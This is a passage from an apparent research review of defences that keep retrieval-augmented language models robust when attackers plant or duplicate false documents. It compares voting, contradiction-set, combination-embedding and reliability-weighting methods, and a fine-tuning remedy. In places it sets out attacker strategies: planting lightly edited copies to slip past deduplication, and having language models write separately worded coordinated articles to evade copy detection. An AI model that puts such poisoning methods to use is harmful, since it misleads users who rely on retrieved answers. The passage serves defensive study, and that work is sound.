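A single planted document can mislead a generator that reads all the retrieved documents together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence in which the model answers the question from each document separately. In one version, the software extracts keywords from these answers and keeps those that occur often enough. The model then writes a final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing the documents again. Another version combines the model's predictions for each successive word.

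Under this design, a planted document can change only the answer based on it, and it can add at most one to the count of any keyword. The researchers could therefore prove that, with one planted document among ten, the final answer to 26% to 38% of short-answer questions would be right whatever that document contained. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten were planted.

On short-answer questions, RobustRAG lowered the success rate of actual attacks with false passages from 37–80% to 3–15%. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It is also poorly suited to questions that require facts from several documents, because the model reads each document separately.

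RobustRAG counts documents, not independent sources, so it offers little protection if copies fill the results. At its default settings for short answers, it keeps a keyword that occurs in two of ten answers. Two copies of a false claim could therefore put a false keyword in the final prompt, although the correct one would usually be there too.

Later methods handle disagreement differently but still depend on planted documents being a minority. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins with a separate answer from each document. It checks every pair of answers for contradictions and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The paper proves that, for long lists of results, the chosen set almost certainly excludes planted documents if these make up at most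 a fifth of the list and the contradiction detector is accurate enough. With a perfect detector, the limit rises to just under half.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every combination of three documents from the eight retrieved and converts each combination into an embedding. It then finds the combination whose embedding lies closest to more than half of the others. The guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations contain no planted document. Eight documents give 56 combinations. One planted document leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers one planted document. It covers two when 12 documents are retrieved and three when 16 are.

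Tan and colleagues compared their method, PRA-RAG, with RobustRAG on Mistral 7B, with about a fifth of the retrieved documents planted. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 46% of the time without a defence, 9% with RobustRAG and 1% with PRA-RAG. PRA-RAG also took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. But on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, PRA-RAG answered 37% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

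| Method | What it compares | Planted documents it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate documents | Tested mainly with 1 of 10; no guarantee at 5 of 10 |
| ReliabilityRAG | Sets of documents that do not contradict each other | Up to a fifth, or just under half with a perfect contradiction detector |
| PRA-RAG | Combinations of three documents | 1 of 8, 2 of 12 or 3 of 16 |
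| Truth discovery | Sources' past answers and shared errors | No fixed number |

In the Eastmere case, five reprints and the laboratory's report would exceed every limit in the table. ReliabilityRAG would keep the five reprints because they form the largest set without contradictions, and it would discard the laboratory's report, the only document that denies the claim.

Removing duplicates first could bring the copies back within these limits. Suppose an attacker plants one original and ten lightly edited copies, and the software has an 8% chance of missing each copy. Then 81% of the time, at most two planted documents remain, or a fifth of a list of ten. Separate answering limits the effect of the few documents that deduplication leaves, so the methods complement each other.

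*ShieldRAG* (2026) also tests each candidate answer against newly retrieved documents, excluding those the answer came from. This could help if the first search happened to favour an attacker's pages, but not if the attacker also planted pages that the second search finds.

The success rate of attacks is also an incomplete measure of these defences, because a system that refuses to answer never gives the attacker's answer but is not useful. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, which filters documents partly by comparing them with the model's own knowledge. A model judge could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 responses on HotpotQA were correct. They warn that a defence may appear to work because it produces vague answers.

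### Weighting sources by reliability

Counting each source once still gives an unreliable source as much influence as a reliable one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives each source one vote, weighted by its estimated reliability. To estimate reliability without human fact-checkers, the system collects each source's answers to a set of test questions, finds the most supported answers and measures how often each source agrees with them. It then recalculates the answers with the new weights and repeats until the weights settle.

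Counting sources instead of copies prevents a source from gaining influence by publishing the same claim on many of its own pages. It does not help when several websites copy each other, because they count as separate sources. Suppose five websites reprint everything from one agency, and three other sources work independently. The five always have a majority, so their answer to every test question becomes the accepted one, and the system estimates their reliability at 100% however often the agency is wrong. The system would need to detect copying before it estimated reliability.

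Other systems judge credibility from the documents themselves. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score documents on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. It gives more weight to criteria on which the documents differ more, and authority and recency received the most. On 200 factual disputes, this method chose the source that people had marked as right 82.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% with equal weights. The researchers caution that the consistency score may favour a wrong majority, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1%.

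A formal method of combining evidence does not solve the problem either if it treats every document as new evidence. In *EVIDENTIALRAG*, Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) give each retrieved passage a degree of support for a claim and a degree of ignorance, then combine the passages. If each passage has support of 0.5 and ignorance of 0.5, two agreeing passages have a combined support of 0.75, and five have 0.97. The formula has no term for copying, so five reprints would count as much as five laboratory reports unless the operator removed duplicates first. The method is better at handling open disagreement, because it can turn conflict between passages into uncertainty and have the system decline to answer.

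A system can also use authority earlier, when it ranks documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a method called RAGRank that adds signals of a source's authority to the retrieval score. This could keep an unknown website's copies out of the top k, but it could also keep out an accurate report from an unknown source.

### Changing how the model responds

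The simplest way to change the model's behaviour is to add a warning to the prompt. Schuster and colleagues tried this, and it reduced the repetition effect but usually did not remove it. The warning weakened the effect of a repeated table more than the effect of two different users supplying the same table, so the models made some use of the distinction between repeated copies and separate sources.

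The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to respond less to repetition. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second version, the student, to minimize:

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D measures how far apart the two models' answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The second term trains the student to answer a prompt in which one of the tables appears twice as the teacher answers when each table appears once.

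They trained the model on conflicts between newspapers and individual people, then tested it on new subjects with government agencies and social media users as the sources. They also prompted the model to consider credibility. The figures below are in percentage points and are averaged over seven training runs.

| Sources compared | Repetition effect before | After | Preference for government before | After |
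|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The repetition effect fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. In the first comparison, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In the second, this preference grew, so the remedy did more than reduce the effect of repetition.

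This is good evidence that training can reduce a model's response to repeated text, but it comes from one small model choosing between two answers based on short tables. The trained model also responded less to a second table from a different user, which is correct if that user copied the first but not if they gathered the information separately. The experiment did not include separately gathered evidence, so it cannot show whether the model learned to discount copies or to discount agreement in general.

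### True claims with a single source

One objection to counting sources is that many true claims have only one. If the first laboratory to test Eastmere's water finds too much lead, its report is the only evidence until someone else tests it. A rule that requires a second source would withhold the warning until then.

The objection is strong against rules that require confirmation. When Metales and colleagues raised the share of true claims with a single source from 20% to 80%, the rule that required two groups accepted 22% of true claims, down from 80%. Removing copies and leaving the decision to a judge did much less harm. With phi4 as the judge, it reduced the share of true claims accepted by between 1 and 3 percentage points at both the 20% and 80% settings.

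The loss for Llama 3.2 on real articles shows that this advantage depends on the judge. If a judge rejects most claims that have only one report, removing the copies will make it reject more true claims. Metales and colleagues suggest letting the judge wait for more evidence before accepting or rejecting a claim. A question-answering system could similarly report what the single source found and say that nobody has confirmed it.

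Grouping mistakes also reduce the share of true claims accepted. In the simulation with phi4, when the chance that the software wrongly merged independent sources rose from 5% to 30%, the share of true claims accepted fell from 49% to 42%. The share of copied false claims accepted did not change, so a detector that merges too much makes a different kind of error from one that merges too little.

### Favouring established institutions

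Reliability weighting can suppress accurate reports from people without standing. If Eastmere's council said the water was safe and a resident published careful test results showing it was not, a system that relied on authority would favour the council's claim. Schuster and colleagues think trusting institutions is generally good, but point out that private interests can capture institutions and that individuals from marginalized groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

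Credibility also depends on the topic. In a 1951 experiment, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although a general ranking of source types would put a newspaper above an individual.

Hwang and colleagues estimate a source's reliability from its past answers, which lets an unknown source gain influence. But their method measures agreement with other sources, so a source that is often right when the others are wrong will get a low score. Checking the estimates against questions with known answers would reduce this problem, but would require the manual fact-checking that the method was meant to avoid. Deduplication does not raise the same concern because it does not require ranking institutions, although keeping only the earliest report favours whoever publishes first.

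### Coordination without copying

The detectors compare what sources publish, so they miss sources that agree in private on a false claim and then write about it separately. In the test on real articles, removing copies barely changed how many of these claims the judges accepted, and the rule that required two groups accepted 99% of them. Merging sources more aggressively helped only a little. In the simulation, wrongly merging 30% of independent sources lowered phi4's acceptance of coordinated false claims from 58% to 48%.

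Coordination takes more work than copying because each source has to produce its own article with its own details, but language models have made that work easy. The entity-novelty test already missed about a quarter of the rewrites with invented details, and an attacker could go further by generating each article from the false claim alone instead of rewriting an original.

A system would need evidence from outside the articles to detect such coordination. Metales and colleagues suggest agency credits, ownership records, publication times and shared errors. Ownership records could show that two apparently separate websites belong to one company, and shared errors could reveal a common source, as they do in truth discovery. The researchers have not tested these signals, and a careful attacker could avoid leaving some of them.
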